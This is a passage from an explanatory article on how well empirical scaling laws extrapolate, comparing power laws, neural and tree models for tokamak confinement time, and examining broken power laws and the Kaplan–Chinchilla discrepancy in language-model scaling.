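At high field, the KAN's squared errors were almost nine times as large as those from always guessing the group's average. One of the ten runs scored below −54, but the other nine still averaged about −2.5. All but four of the high-field measurements came from Alcator C-Mod, so the networks' training data contained almost nothing like them. A KAN builds its curved functions from splines, which are polynomial pieces that each cover a limited range, and these functions may not continue sensibly beyond the range the pieces cover.

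The power law was not always the safer choice, since the ordinary network did much better on large machines. The power law's score on those machines was low but hardly varied between runs (standard deviation 0.008), so agreement between repeated fits does not show that a prediction is accurate.

The last row of the table covers only spherical tokamaks. Every curve failed there because none of the remaining data came from spherical tokamaks.

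### Correcting the power law instead of replacing it

To build the hybrid, Wang and colleagues first fitted a power law and fixed its exponents. They then trained a network on the remaining errors:

$$\ln\tau_E = f_{\text{PL}} + \Delta,$$

where $f_{\text{PL}}$ is the logarithm of the power law's prediction and $\Delta$ is the network's correction. The training penalised large corrections. To choose the strength of the penalty for the high-field test, they checked candidates on the tenth of the training data with the highest fields. This let them avoid corrections that already made predictions worse near the edge of the data.

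The hybrid nearly matched the KAN on random splits and beat it in every other group except the spherical tokamaks, where both failed. It beat the plain power law on large machines and on unusual combinations of inputs. At high field it scored 0.44, far better than the KAN but well below the power law's 0.78.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by shrinking the correction for plasmas unlike the training data. They multiplied $\Delta$ by

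$$g = e^{-\rho d^2/9},$$

where $d$ is a plasma's distance from the centre of the training data, after allowing for the spread of the nine inputs and the correlations between them. The constant $\rho$ sets how quickly the correction fades. Far from the data, $g$ approaches zero and the prediction returns to the power law.

At high field, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.76, and nine of the ten runs improved. On large machines, it fell from 0.64 to 0.60 because the method suppressed corrections that had been useful. Distance was a weak guide to whether a correction would help, since its rank correlation with the harm done was only 0.14 at high field and 0.01 on large machines. Wang and colleagues also chose $\rho$ separately for each test, using the edge of the training data in the relevant direction, so a real forecast would require knowing in advance which way the new machine differs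 from the old ones.

### Holding out one machine at a time

Holding back all the data from one tokamak is closer to a designer's task, since a designer has no measurements from the new machine. Hammett, Dorland and Kotschenreuther (2003), in *Cross-Validation Estimates of Statistical Uncertainties in Empirical Tokamak Scalings*, did this with a 1993 H-mode formula fitted to data from six tokamaks. When they predicted JET from the other five machines, the typical error in the logarithm of confinement time was 0.41. Standard statistics, which treat every measurement as independent, gave an expected error of 0.14. JET's confinement times were on average about a third shorter than predicted.

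Hammett and colleagues repeated the test with the formula and data behind IPB98(y,2), which covered nine tokamaks. The average error for a held-out machine was 0.22, compared with an expected 0.14. They estimated from the size of such gaps that about 29 measurements contained as much information as one independent measurement. The 1,310 measurements behind IPB98(y,2) were therefore equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the uncertainty in a predicted average was six times the standard estimate.

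A stricter version of the test uses only the past. Butt and colleagues put the tokamaks in order of their starting dates and predicted each from its predecessors. The typical error was smallest with three inputs and grew as they added more, although the fit to the whole database kept improving. In another test they fitted formulas to the shorter confinement times and predicted some of the longest. Formulas with one or two inputs did badly, but three inputs did about as well as nine. Their three-input formula is

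$$\tau_E = 0.123\,I^{1.31}P^{-0.49}R^{1.05},$$

multiplied by 0.896 for metal walls.

*FusionFlux*, an open-source analysis of 6,228 H-mode measurements, compares power laws with models built from decision trees. The table gives the project's own figures for the typical error in logarithms on three tests. The easiest test leaves out whole pulses but fits the models to other pulses from the same machines. The next leaves out one machine at a time, for 13 machines. The hardest fits the models to the 14 smallest machines and predicts the four largest, a proportional jump in size about as big as the one from the largest machine in the database to ITER.

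| Model | New pulses | New machine | Larger machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.128 | 0.465 | 0.938 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.130 | 0.359 | 1.072 |
| Power law | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.278 |
| IPB98(y,2), as published | 0.199 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Guessing the average | 0.869 | 0.994 | 1.459 |

The random forest had the smallest error on new pulses, but it did worse than the fitted power law on all 13 held-out machines. On the larger machines, its typical error was a factor of 2.6, compared with 32% for the power law. The figures for IPB98(y,2) are not true predictions, because its original data included many of these machines. The analysis shows the same reversal as Wang and colleagues' work, with different models and a stricter way of dividing the data, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses much the same data.

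### Why an average of past results cannot exceed them

A decision tree sorts measurements into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current is above 2 megaamperes. It then predicts the average result of the group to which a new case belongs. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Each of its predictions is therefore a weighted average of past results,

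$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and a weighted average cannot be larger than the largest $y_i$. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees instead, so this exact limit does not apply. But each tree gives a constant value beyond its last dividing point, so the total also stops changing outside the data.

The longest confinement time in the FusionFlux data is 1.32 seconds. The random forest predicts 0.44 seconds for ITER, so no adjustment of its settings could raise that to the 2.86 seconds given by a power law fitted to the same data. The same problem arises within the database when *FusionFlux* leaves JET out of the training data, because 48% of JET's measurements have longer confinement times than any from the remaining machines.

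This failure does not show up on a machine whose size is within the range of the data, such as JT-60SA, a large tokamak in Japan with a major radius of 2.96 metres. Five of the project's models, including both kinds of tree model, predict confinement times for it between 0.42 and 0.48 seconds. For ITER, the same five models' predictions differ by a factor of more than eight.

A flexible model can still extrapolate well, depending on how its curve continues where there are no data. *FusionFlux* also tests Gaussian processes, which predict a new result from its similarity to past ones. With local similarity alone, the predictions return to the average of the training data as the inputs move away from it, and the error on the larger machines is 1.95, worse than guessing the average. Adding a power-law trend to the local similarity reduces that error to 0.191 and gives the smallest error of all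 on new pulses, 0.112.

A curve that can keep rising may still predict badly. Adding squared terms to the power law raised the median error for a held-out machine only from 0.22 to 0.24, but the largest error among the 13 machines rose from 0.29 to 1.08, which means the prediction was off by a factor of three. With cubed terms the largest error reached 4.6, a factor of about 100. A designer who will build only one machine has more reason to worry about the worst case than the median.

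Extra inputs can help a flexible model beat a power law on familiar species without helping it do so on new ones. The project tested this on 3,599 plants of 53 species, using measurements such as stem diameter to predict mass. On familiar species, the best tree-based model did 1.7% worse than the power law with diameter alone, but 6.8% better with height, leaf area and leaf mass as well. On species absent from its training data, it was always worse than the power law, and adding the inputs widened the gap from 10.5% to 13.4%.

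### Deriving Kadomtsev's constraint

Physics can also narrow the choice of exponents. Suppose that a few dimensionless quantities, together with the plasma's shape and composition, determine how it loses heat. Two plasmas of different size that match in all of these then behave identically apart from scale. A confinement formula must be consistent with this, so its exponents must satisfy an equation called Kadomtsev's constraint, after the Soviet physicist Boris Kadomtsev.

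For a plasma of size $L$ and temperature $T$, the quantities are

$$\rho_* \propto \frac{\sqrt{T}}{BL}, \qquad \beta \propto \frac{nT}{B^2}, \qquad \nu_* \propto \frac{nL}{T^2}, \qquad q \propto \frac{BL}{I}.$$

Here $\rho_*$ is the radius of the ions' circular paths relative to the plasma's size, $\beta$ is the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, $\nu_*$ measures how often particles collide, and $q$ is the safety factor. Ions circle the magnetic field at a rate proportional to $B$, so $B\tau_E$ is proportional to the number of circles they complete in one confinement time. This number must also be the same in both plasmas.

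Now change the size and keep all four quantities fixed. A constant $\rho_*$ requires $T \propto B^2L^2$. Putting this into $\beta$ gives $n \propto L^{-2}$, and a constant $\nu_*$ then gives $T \propto L^{-1/2}$. The remaining quantities follow:

$$B \propto L^{-5/4}, \qquad I \propto BL \propto L^{-1/4}, \qquad \tau_E \propto \frac{1}{B} \propto L^{5/4}.$$

The loss power is the stored energy divided by the confinement time, so

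$$P \propto \frac{nTL^3}{\tau_E} \propto L^{-3/4}.$$

A power law has to reproduce this growth in confinement time. Let $a_R$, $a_I$, $a_B$, $a_n$ and $a_P$ be its exponents for size, current, field, density and power. Matching the powers of $L$ gives

$$\frac54 = a_R - \frac{a_I}{4} - \frac{5a_B}{4} - 2a_n - \frac{3a_P}{4},$$

and multiplying by four gives Kadomtsev's constraint:

$$4a_R - a_I - 5a_B - 8a_n - 3a_P = 5.$$

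For IPB98(y,2) the left side is

$$4(1.97) - 0.93 - 5(0.15) - 8(0.41) + 3(0.69) = 4.99,$$

which matches the required value to within the rounding of the exponents. ITPA20-IL gives 4.85.

The three-input formula from Butt and colleagues gives only about 4.4. It has no terms for field or density, so its exponents include the effects that field and density usually had in past machines. The formula may predict well for a machine whose field and density follow the old pattern, but it cannot describe the effects of varying them independently of its three inputs.

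### What physical constraints gain

An analyst can impose the constraint by searching only sets of exponents that satisfy it. In the *FusionFlux* tests, this barely changed the fit to the whole database, whose data already nearly satisfied the constraint. But it reduced the error on larger machines from 0.278 to 0.254, and it helped at all 15 points where the project divided small machines from large ones. With few machines, collinearity leaves some combinations of exponents poorly determined, and the constraint supplies some of the missing information.

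A stronger assumption is that collisions have no effect on confinement. Then $\nu_*$ can vary freely, and a second equation follows. At fixed size, constant $\rho_*$ and $\beta$ require $T \propto B^2$ and constant density, while constant $q$ requires $I \propto B$. The confinement time is again proportional to $1/B$, so the loss power grows as $B^3$. The exponents must therefore satisfy

$$a_I + a_B + 3a_P = -1.$$

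IPB98(y,2) gives −0.99. Imposing both equations reduced the error on larger machines to 0.183, the lowest in the project's comparison, although it made the fit to the whole database very slightly worse. The benefit would not have shown up in an ordinary test on new pulses, where the error was 0.182 with the constraints and 0.181 without them.

The project's predictions for larger machines got worse when it also assumed that confinement does not depend on $\beta$, even though experiments on DIII-D and JET had found virtually no such dependence. An assumption that holds in dedicated experiments can therefore make a forecast worse, and nothing in the fit showed beforehand when to stop adding physical constraints.

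The constraints also matter less when large machines are in the data. With all 18 tokamaks in the fit, the prediction for ITER is 2.84 seconds with both constraints and 2.86 without them.

Kadomtsev's constraint relates machines only if their dimensionless quantities are the same, so it does not determine how confinement changes as $\rho_*$ falls to the lower value expected in ITER. It also holds only if the list of these quantities is complete. Impurity radiation and gas released by the wall involve atomic processes that do not scale in the same way, so the constraint cannot correct for a change from carbon to tungsten walls. It does not require a power law either, since any function of the dimensionless quantities would satisfy it.

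### When no single exponent describes the data

Garcia and Cambon, in *On the universality of power laws for tokamak plasma predictions*, showed how a power law could be the wrong kind of formula. In one series of experiments on JET with its metal wall, confinement fell with power only as $P^{-0.12}$, compared with $P^{-0.69}$ in IPB98(y,2). The heating beams supplied fast ions as well as heat, and simulations indicated that the pressure of the fast ions weakened the turbulence. Extra power therefore heated the plasma and also reduced the heat it lost through turbulence.

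Garcia and Cambon built a simple model of heat flow that included this effect, and adjusted it to match the JET result. They then varied the safety factor profile and fitted power laws to the model's output. For one profile, the fitted exponent was −0.34 with heating between 5 and 7.5 megawatts, but almost exactly zero when they extended the range to 15.5 megawatts. For another profile, the same extension changed the exponent only from −0.48 to −0.44. When they moved the heating away from the centre, the exponent was −0.50 for every profile.

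In the version of the model adjusted to JET, the confinement time fell until the heating power reached about 10.5 megawatts, then rose. A power law in heating power cannot have a minimum. The model shows how an exponent can mislead, but it does not establish what will happen in ITER, because it covers only the core of the plasma and treats its density as uniform.

### Broken power laws for neural networks

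Researchers who study neural networks can check an extrapolation by training a larger model, and a simple fit sometimes predicts the result well. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling formula to models trained on data from particle collisions, using 136 combinations of model size and compute, each using at most $3\times10^{18}$ operations. It then tested the formula on five more models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The formula predicted all five losses to within 1%, with an average error of 0.26%.

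Other results bend on logarithmic axes even after the analyst allows for a minimum loss. One remedy is to add a second power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses

$$L(C) = a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f},$$

where $C$ is compute and $a$ is the minimum loss. The term that shrinks more slowly eventually accounts for most of the reducible loss, so a sum of this kind can describe a curve that becomes flatter but not one that becomes steeper.

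Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, used a different curve for models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C} + E.$$

On logarithmic axes, the part above the floor $E$ is a parabola whose slope, $\alpha - 2\gamma\ln C$, changes steadily as compute grows. Zholus and colleagues report accurate predictions well beyond the compute used in the fit. Anyone who extends the curve much further assumes the slope will keep changing at the same rate.

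Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more general formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,g_1(x)\,g_2(x)\cdots g_n(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as training data or compute, and $y$ is the error. Each factor $g_i$ produces one break, near $x = d_i$:

$$g_i(x) = \bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{-f_i c_i}.$$

This factor is close to 1 well below the break and behaves like $(x/d_i)^{-c_i}$ well above it, where it adds $c_i$ to the steepness of the curve. A small $f_i$ makes the change sharp, and a large one spreads it over a wide range of $x$.

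The earlier example of a plasma with two competing heat losses has exactly this form. If density $n$ is measured in units of its starting value, the confinement time is $n/(1+n/4)$, which has a break at four times the starting density and $f_1 = 1$.

To test the formula, Caballero and colleagues fitted it to results from smaller amounts of training data and used it to predict results for larger amounts. Compared with four simpler formulas, it gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. The runner-up was best on only 10 of the image tasks and 2 of the language tasks.

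These counts do not measure the size of the errors, and the extra flexibility sometimes made them larger. On one image task, the broken power law had a typical error of about 19%, compared with 8% for a plain power law. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so Caballero and colleagues recommend holding back the largest cases in the fitted data and choosing the number of breaks that predicts them best.

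### Unified scaling laws for several inputs

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the method to several inputs that vary at once, such as model size, training data and number of training steps. The basic component is

$$K = b\prod_i x_i^{-c_{i0}}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{\prod_i x_i^{c_{ij}}}{d_j}\right)^{1/|f_j|}\right)^{-f_j}.$$

A break now occurs wherever $\prod_i x_i^{c_{ij}} = d_j$. With two inputs, this is a line on logarithmic axes instead of a single point, so the amount of data at which the trend changes can depend on the size of the model. The full formula combines several of these components with a minimum error and a limit for random guessing. It also has terms for cases where increasing an input can worsen performance, such as repeating the same training data too many times.

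The new formula gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their loss formula, it reduced the typical error on held-out points from 1.7% to 0.4%.

The comparison also included the basic component $K$ alone. With enough breaks, $K$ can approximate any curve that the full formula can, yet it was best on only two image tasks and no language task. Caballero and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure they imposed. For example, when only training data is scarce, the remaining error has to depend on the amount of data alone. As with Kadomtsev's constraint, extrapolation improved because the researchers ruled out some curves that would have fitted the past data.

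### A break beyond the data

Even the right formula cannot reveal a break that has not yet affected the data. Take a curve with one break at $x = d$, no floor and $c_1 = 0.5$. If the break is gradual, with $f_1 = 1$, the error at a tenth of $d$ is already

$$1 - 1.1^{-0.5} \approx 4.7\%$$

below the old power law, and careful measurements might detect the difference. If the break is sharp, with $f_1 = 0.1$, the difference at the same point is about five parts in a trillion. At ten times $d$, the old power law overestimates the error by a factor of more than three in both cases.

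Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each amount of data, they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed data up to about 415 examples, where the break occurred.

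The 2026 formula has the same limitation. It correctly extrapolated performance on a task where models make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

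## Training choices that language-model scaling laws leave out

Researchers who fit the same kind of curve can get very different exponents if they train their models differently. The best-known case is a disagreement about how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text.

### Two fits with different advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves only $C^{0.27}$ for the amount of text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With 1,000 times more compute, the two fits give:

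| | Growth in model size | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Their results followed straight lines on logarithmic axes with no visible bend, but they knew the trends had to end somewhere. If developers kept favoring model size over data, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with so little text. They estimated that this contradiction would arise at about $9\times10^{23}$ operations, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and considered it many orders of magnitude away. By 2021, training Gopher had used about two-thirds of that compute.

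### The cost of the first fit

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the 2020 result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Most had far more parameters than their predecessors but were trained on a similar amount of text, around 300 billion tokens.

The corrected loss formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the waste. Gopher's predicted loss is 0.1824 above the floor. Chinchilla's is 0.1567, and Chinchilla is close to the best division of its budget. Along the best division, this part of the loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, so a well-proportioned model could match Gopher with

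$$\left(\frac{0.1567}{0.1824}\right)^{1/0.178} \approx 0.43$$

of Chinchilla's compute. That is about half of what Gopher used. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for other models, with compute taken as $6ND$.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 50% |
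| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | about 100% |

These percentages are approximate, because the formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters and the larger models were trained on different text. They also leave out the cost of running the models after training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train models on much more text than the best division would suggest.

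Two comparisons give direct evidence that the first fit led to poor choices of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models at $10^{21}$ operations, one at the size the first fit predicted to be best and one at the size their own fit predicted, and the second had a clear advantage. They also compared Chinchilla with Gopher. They did not test budgets between those of the two comparisons.

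### Parameter counting, warm-up and tuning

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Developers usually raise the rate gradually at the start of training (the warm-up) and lower it later (the decay). Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for nearly all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this was why the two groups' results differed, since a model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose learning rate has already decayed.

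Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They began with choices close to those of Kaplan and colleagues, then changed them one at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change.

| Training and counting method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
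| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights.

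The largest change came from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out those that convert tokens into numbers at the input and those that convert the results into token probabilities at the output. The output layer does a large share of the arithmetic in a small model, so leaving it out understated compute by roughly 90% for the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained and 10% for the largest.

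Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They began with the Chinchilla loss formula and related total parameters $N_T$ to the count $N$ without vocabulary parameters:

$$N_T = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}.$$

Vocabulary parameters make up 83% of a model with a million other parameters, half of one with 10 million others, and under 5% of one with a billion others. Pearce and Song simulated training over the range of model sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. When they left out the vocabulary parameters, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, and the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary parameters.

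Every model in the 2020 study had a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models would have done best with less text than that, but they had to train for longer to get past the warm-up. The batch size was also the same for nearly every run, so runs with small compute budgets made only a few hundred weight updates. Porian and colleagues therefore chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size.

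Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured mismatched decay as the explanation. The final fit used no decay and still gave an exponent of about 0.5. Decay lowers the loss, especially with more compute, but it has little effect on how best to split the compute budget between model size and training data.

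Pearce and Song attributed most of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues also found a substantial effect from learning-rate warm-up. The findings differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73. Pearce and Song's experiments also used about a thousandth as much compute as those of Porian and colleagues.

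### How a training recipe changes an exponent

All three problems were worst for small models, which is why they changed the exponent and not just the overall level. Porian and colleagues used budgets that differed by a factor of 2,048. Suppose a fault makes the best amount of text seem 2.1 times too large at the smallest budget, and that its effect fades steadily to nothing at the largest. The amount of text then seems to grow too slowly and the model size too fast. The error in the exponent is

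$$\frac{\ln 2.1}{\ln 2048} \approx 0.10.$$

Chinchilla's compute budget was about 23,000 times the largest budget in these experiments. Over that range, overestimating the exponent that relates model size to compute by 0.10 makes the recommended model 2.7 times too large.

More generally, let $h$ stand for the training recipe: the learning rate, batch size, text and everything else the developers choose. The lowest loss possible at a given model size and amount of text is

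$$L^*(N,D) = \min_h L(N,D,h).$$

Researchers measure the loss with a particular recipe $h_0$, which is

$$L(N,D,h_0) = L^*(N,D) + \delta(N,D).$$

If the shortfall $\delta$ is the same for every model, it only raises the floor of the curve. If it shrinks as models grow, the loss appears to fall faster with size than it would under good training, and the fitted exponents include this effect. The fit therefore describes the models together with their training recipe. Changing the recipe requires either a new fit or a tested rule for adapting the old one.

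The problem did not show up in the usual fit statistics. The fits closest to the 2020 method had R-squared values of 0.998 and 0.999, as high as those of the corrected fits. On RefinedWeb, the 95% interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85, well above 0.5, because it accounted only for random error under that training recipe.

Poor training made the loss of small models too high, and leaving out the output layer understated their compute. These two errors nearly cancelled in the plot of loss against compute, so the original curve lay almost on top of the corrected one. The predicted loss was therefore not a reliable sign that the advice about model size was badly wrong.

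After applying every correction, Porian and colleagues extrapolated their RefinedWeb fit to Chinchilla's compute budget and predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Researchers can therefore use small experiments to make good predictions about much larger models.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to the compute budget. Two methods found the best size for each budget directly and gave 0.50 and 0.49. The third used the loss formula and gave 0.46, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's study had fewer than 500.

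The early stop in the fitting program also made the estimated uncertainty too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it by refitting the formula to many random samples of their data, but each refit stopped almost where it started, so the results hardly varied. The corrected exponent of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.02.

A difference of 0.05 in the exponent, together with the other constants, greatly changed the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the published formula implied about 70. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods and the corrected formula.

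Other checks also support this ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla study's published parameter counts differed from those given by a standard formula by up to 15.2%, but refitting with different counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a neural network fitted the same training runs better than the loss formula did. The best division of compute was similar with either curve, so the advice does not depend much on the formula's exact shape.

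### How much tuning small models need

A 2025 survey of more than 50 scaling studies found that most left out details needed to reproduce them. It also concluded that fits to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such fits can work if researchers tune the models thoroughly enough.

One study fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and reserved models with 268 million for the final test. It then repeated the fit with different numbers of training configurations, which are combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 configurations at each scale, no scaling relationship was visible, and with 16, the data were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the relationship was clear but extrapolation was poor. Extrapolation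 was accurate only with 256 configurations.

Small models need more tuning because fewer of their possible configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. If $p$ is this share, the chance that at least one of $n$ random configurations comes that close is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Configurations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
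|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

The smaller model needs about four times as many attempts for the same chance of success. An accurate fit probably needs results well within 0.1 bits of the best, which may be why 64 configurations were not enough. If all models get the same number of attempts, small models will tend to fall further short of their best loss, and the fitted curve will be too steep.

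Thorough tuning is practical for small models. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. One run of a billion-parameter model then uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues found that tuning mattered more than any other choice. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable fits. This does not contradict Pearce and Song's earlier work on counting, because Pearce and Song predicted the best model size for a given budget, while Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss. By contrast, including decay barely changed the exponent for model size but reduced the squared error of the loss predictions by 98%.

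Their results also support part of the survey's warning. Several independent fits, each to 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, agreed well near the data but spread apart when extended, because each gave a different value for the floor. Small models are so far above the floor that they reveal little about it.

Two hypothetical loss curves show how much the floor, the loss a curve approaches as models grow, can affect extrapolation. Suppose both curves give a loss of 4.23 at 4 million parameters and 2.95 at 34 million, but one has a floor of 1.8 and the other a floor of 1.5. Between those sizes, they never differ by more than about 0.5%. At 70 billion parameters, the first gives 1.88 and the second 1.65, so the first is about 14% higher.

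Uncertainty about the floor affected a comparison of two network designs. Lourie and colleagues tested whether normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a stable scale, work better before or after each main processing step. In fits with a separate floor for each design, the "after" design eventually won, but only at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both designs shared a floor, the "before" design stayed ahead. They preferred "before" because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune, and other researchers had already reached the same conclusion by other means.

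The survey and the newer experiments are compatible. Researchers rarely try hundreds of configurations at each model size, so many published fits to small models may well be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues showed that careful tuning can make such fits reliable, but their largest test model was only eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

### Predicting the learning rate

Developers can't tune hundreds of configurations on the largest models, so they find the best learning rate on smaller runs and extrapolate. They usually assume that the best rate follows a power law in model size and amount of training text. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on models with 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate followed a power law over short ranges,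 but at larger scales it was higher than the value extrapolated from smaller runs.

Yang and colleagues got better predictions from the effective learning rate. In most layers of these networks, normalisation cancels any overall change in the size of the weights (the layer's parameters), so only their direction matters. The effective learning rate measures how much each adjustment changes that direction. With a low learning rate, the weights take a long time to settle at a stable size. Yang and colleagues argue that a higher rate helps by shortening this phase, which bends the trend upwards. Experiments with an optimiser that directly sets the effective rate supported their explanation.

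The table shows how much extra compute the 707-million-parameter model would need to make up for a badly predicted learning rate. Yang and colleagues predicted the rate from shorter runs of the same model, and the first column gives the compute used for those runs as a share of the full run's compute.

| Compute spent on shorter runs | Extra compute, ordinary rate | Extra compute, effective rate |
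|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The ordinary rule works nearly as well when the shorter runs are close to the target length. The effective rate is more useful for long extrapolations, although these experiments used models much smaller than the largest current ones.

### Repeated text and changes in quality

The choice of training text can also affect the fitted exponent. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 for the best model size on OpenWebText2 and thought the data's quality made it higher than on other text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text, because the dataset was small for DeepSeek's training budget.

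Language models often train on the same text more than once because good text is scarce. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web documents by quality and trained models on mixtures that favoured the best ones. In the most selective mixture, 80% of the training text came from the top 5% of documents, so models trained on each of those documents about 16 times. A conventional power law in compute closely fitted the losses of models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but predicted too low a loss for larger ones.

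The conventional formula fails because it counts repeated tokens as new ones. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, replace the number of tokens from a scarce source with an effective number,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $r$ is the number of times the model sees them, and $r_1$ is a constant that the fit determines. Early repeats count almost fully, and later ones add less and less. If $r_1$ were 15, for example, 20 passes would be worth only 11.8 passes of new text. Counting all 20 as new would make the data term in the Chinchilla formula about 18% too low.

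Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful general text. The scarce text remained useful for up to 15 to 20 passes, whereas earlier work in which all the text repeated had suggested a limit of about four. The general text keeps supplying new material, which delays when the model starts to memorise the scarce text and its loss on new examples rises. A limit measured on one kind of training set can therefore be wrong for another.

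Accounting for repeated text improved predictions, but much more in some tests than in others. Sedova and colleagues fitted formulas to the first half of each run and predicted the second half. On German, R-squared was 0.95 for the formula that accounted for repetition and 0.78 for one that treated repeats as new text. When they predicted the largest model's results from smaller models, the scores were only 0.65 and 0.59, respectively. These scores give extra weight to runs with heavy repetition, which are the hardest to predict.

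Liu and colleagues reported much smaller errors with a formula that includes both quality and repetition. They fitted it to 27 runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters. On new mixtures and on models with up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. They measured loss on five question-answering benchmarks, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Small errors also do not guarantee choosing a good mixture, because the losses of different mixtures may differ by similarly small amounts. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76.

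The best mixture also changes with scale. With 500 billion tokens of source text and 300 billion tokens of training, Liu and colleagues' formula takes 76% of the training text from the top 5% of documents for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but 55% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share falls to 40% if the larger model trains on a trillion tokens. Sedova and colleagues also found that larger models did best with fewer repeats, because they memorise text sooner. A developer who chose a mixture using small models and kept it for a much larger one would probably repeat the best text too often.

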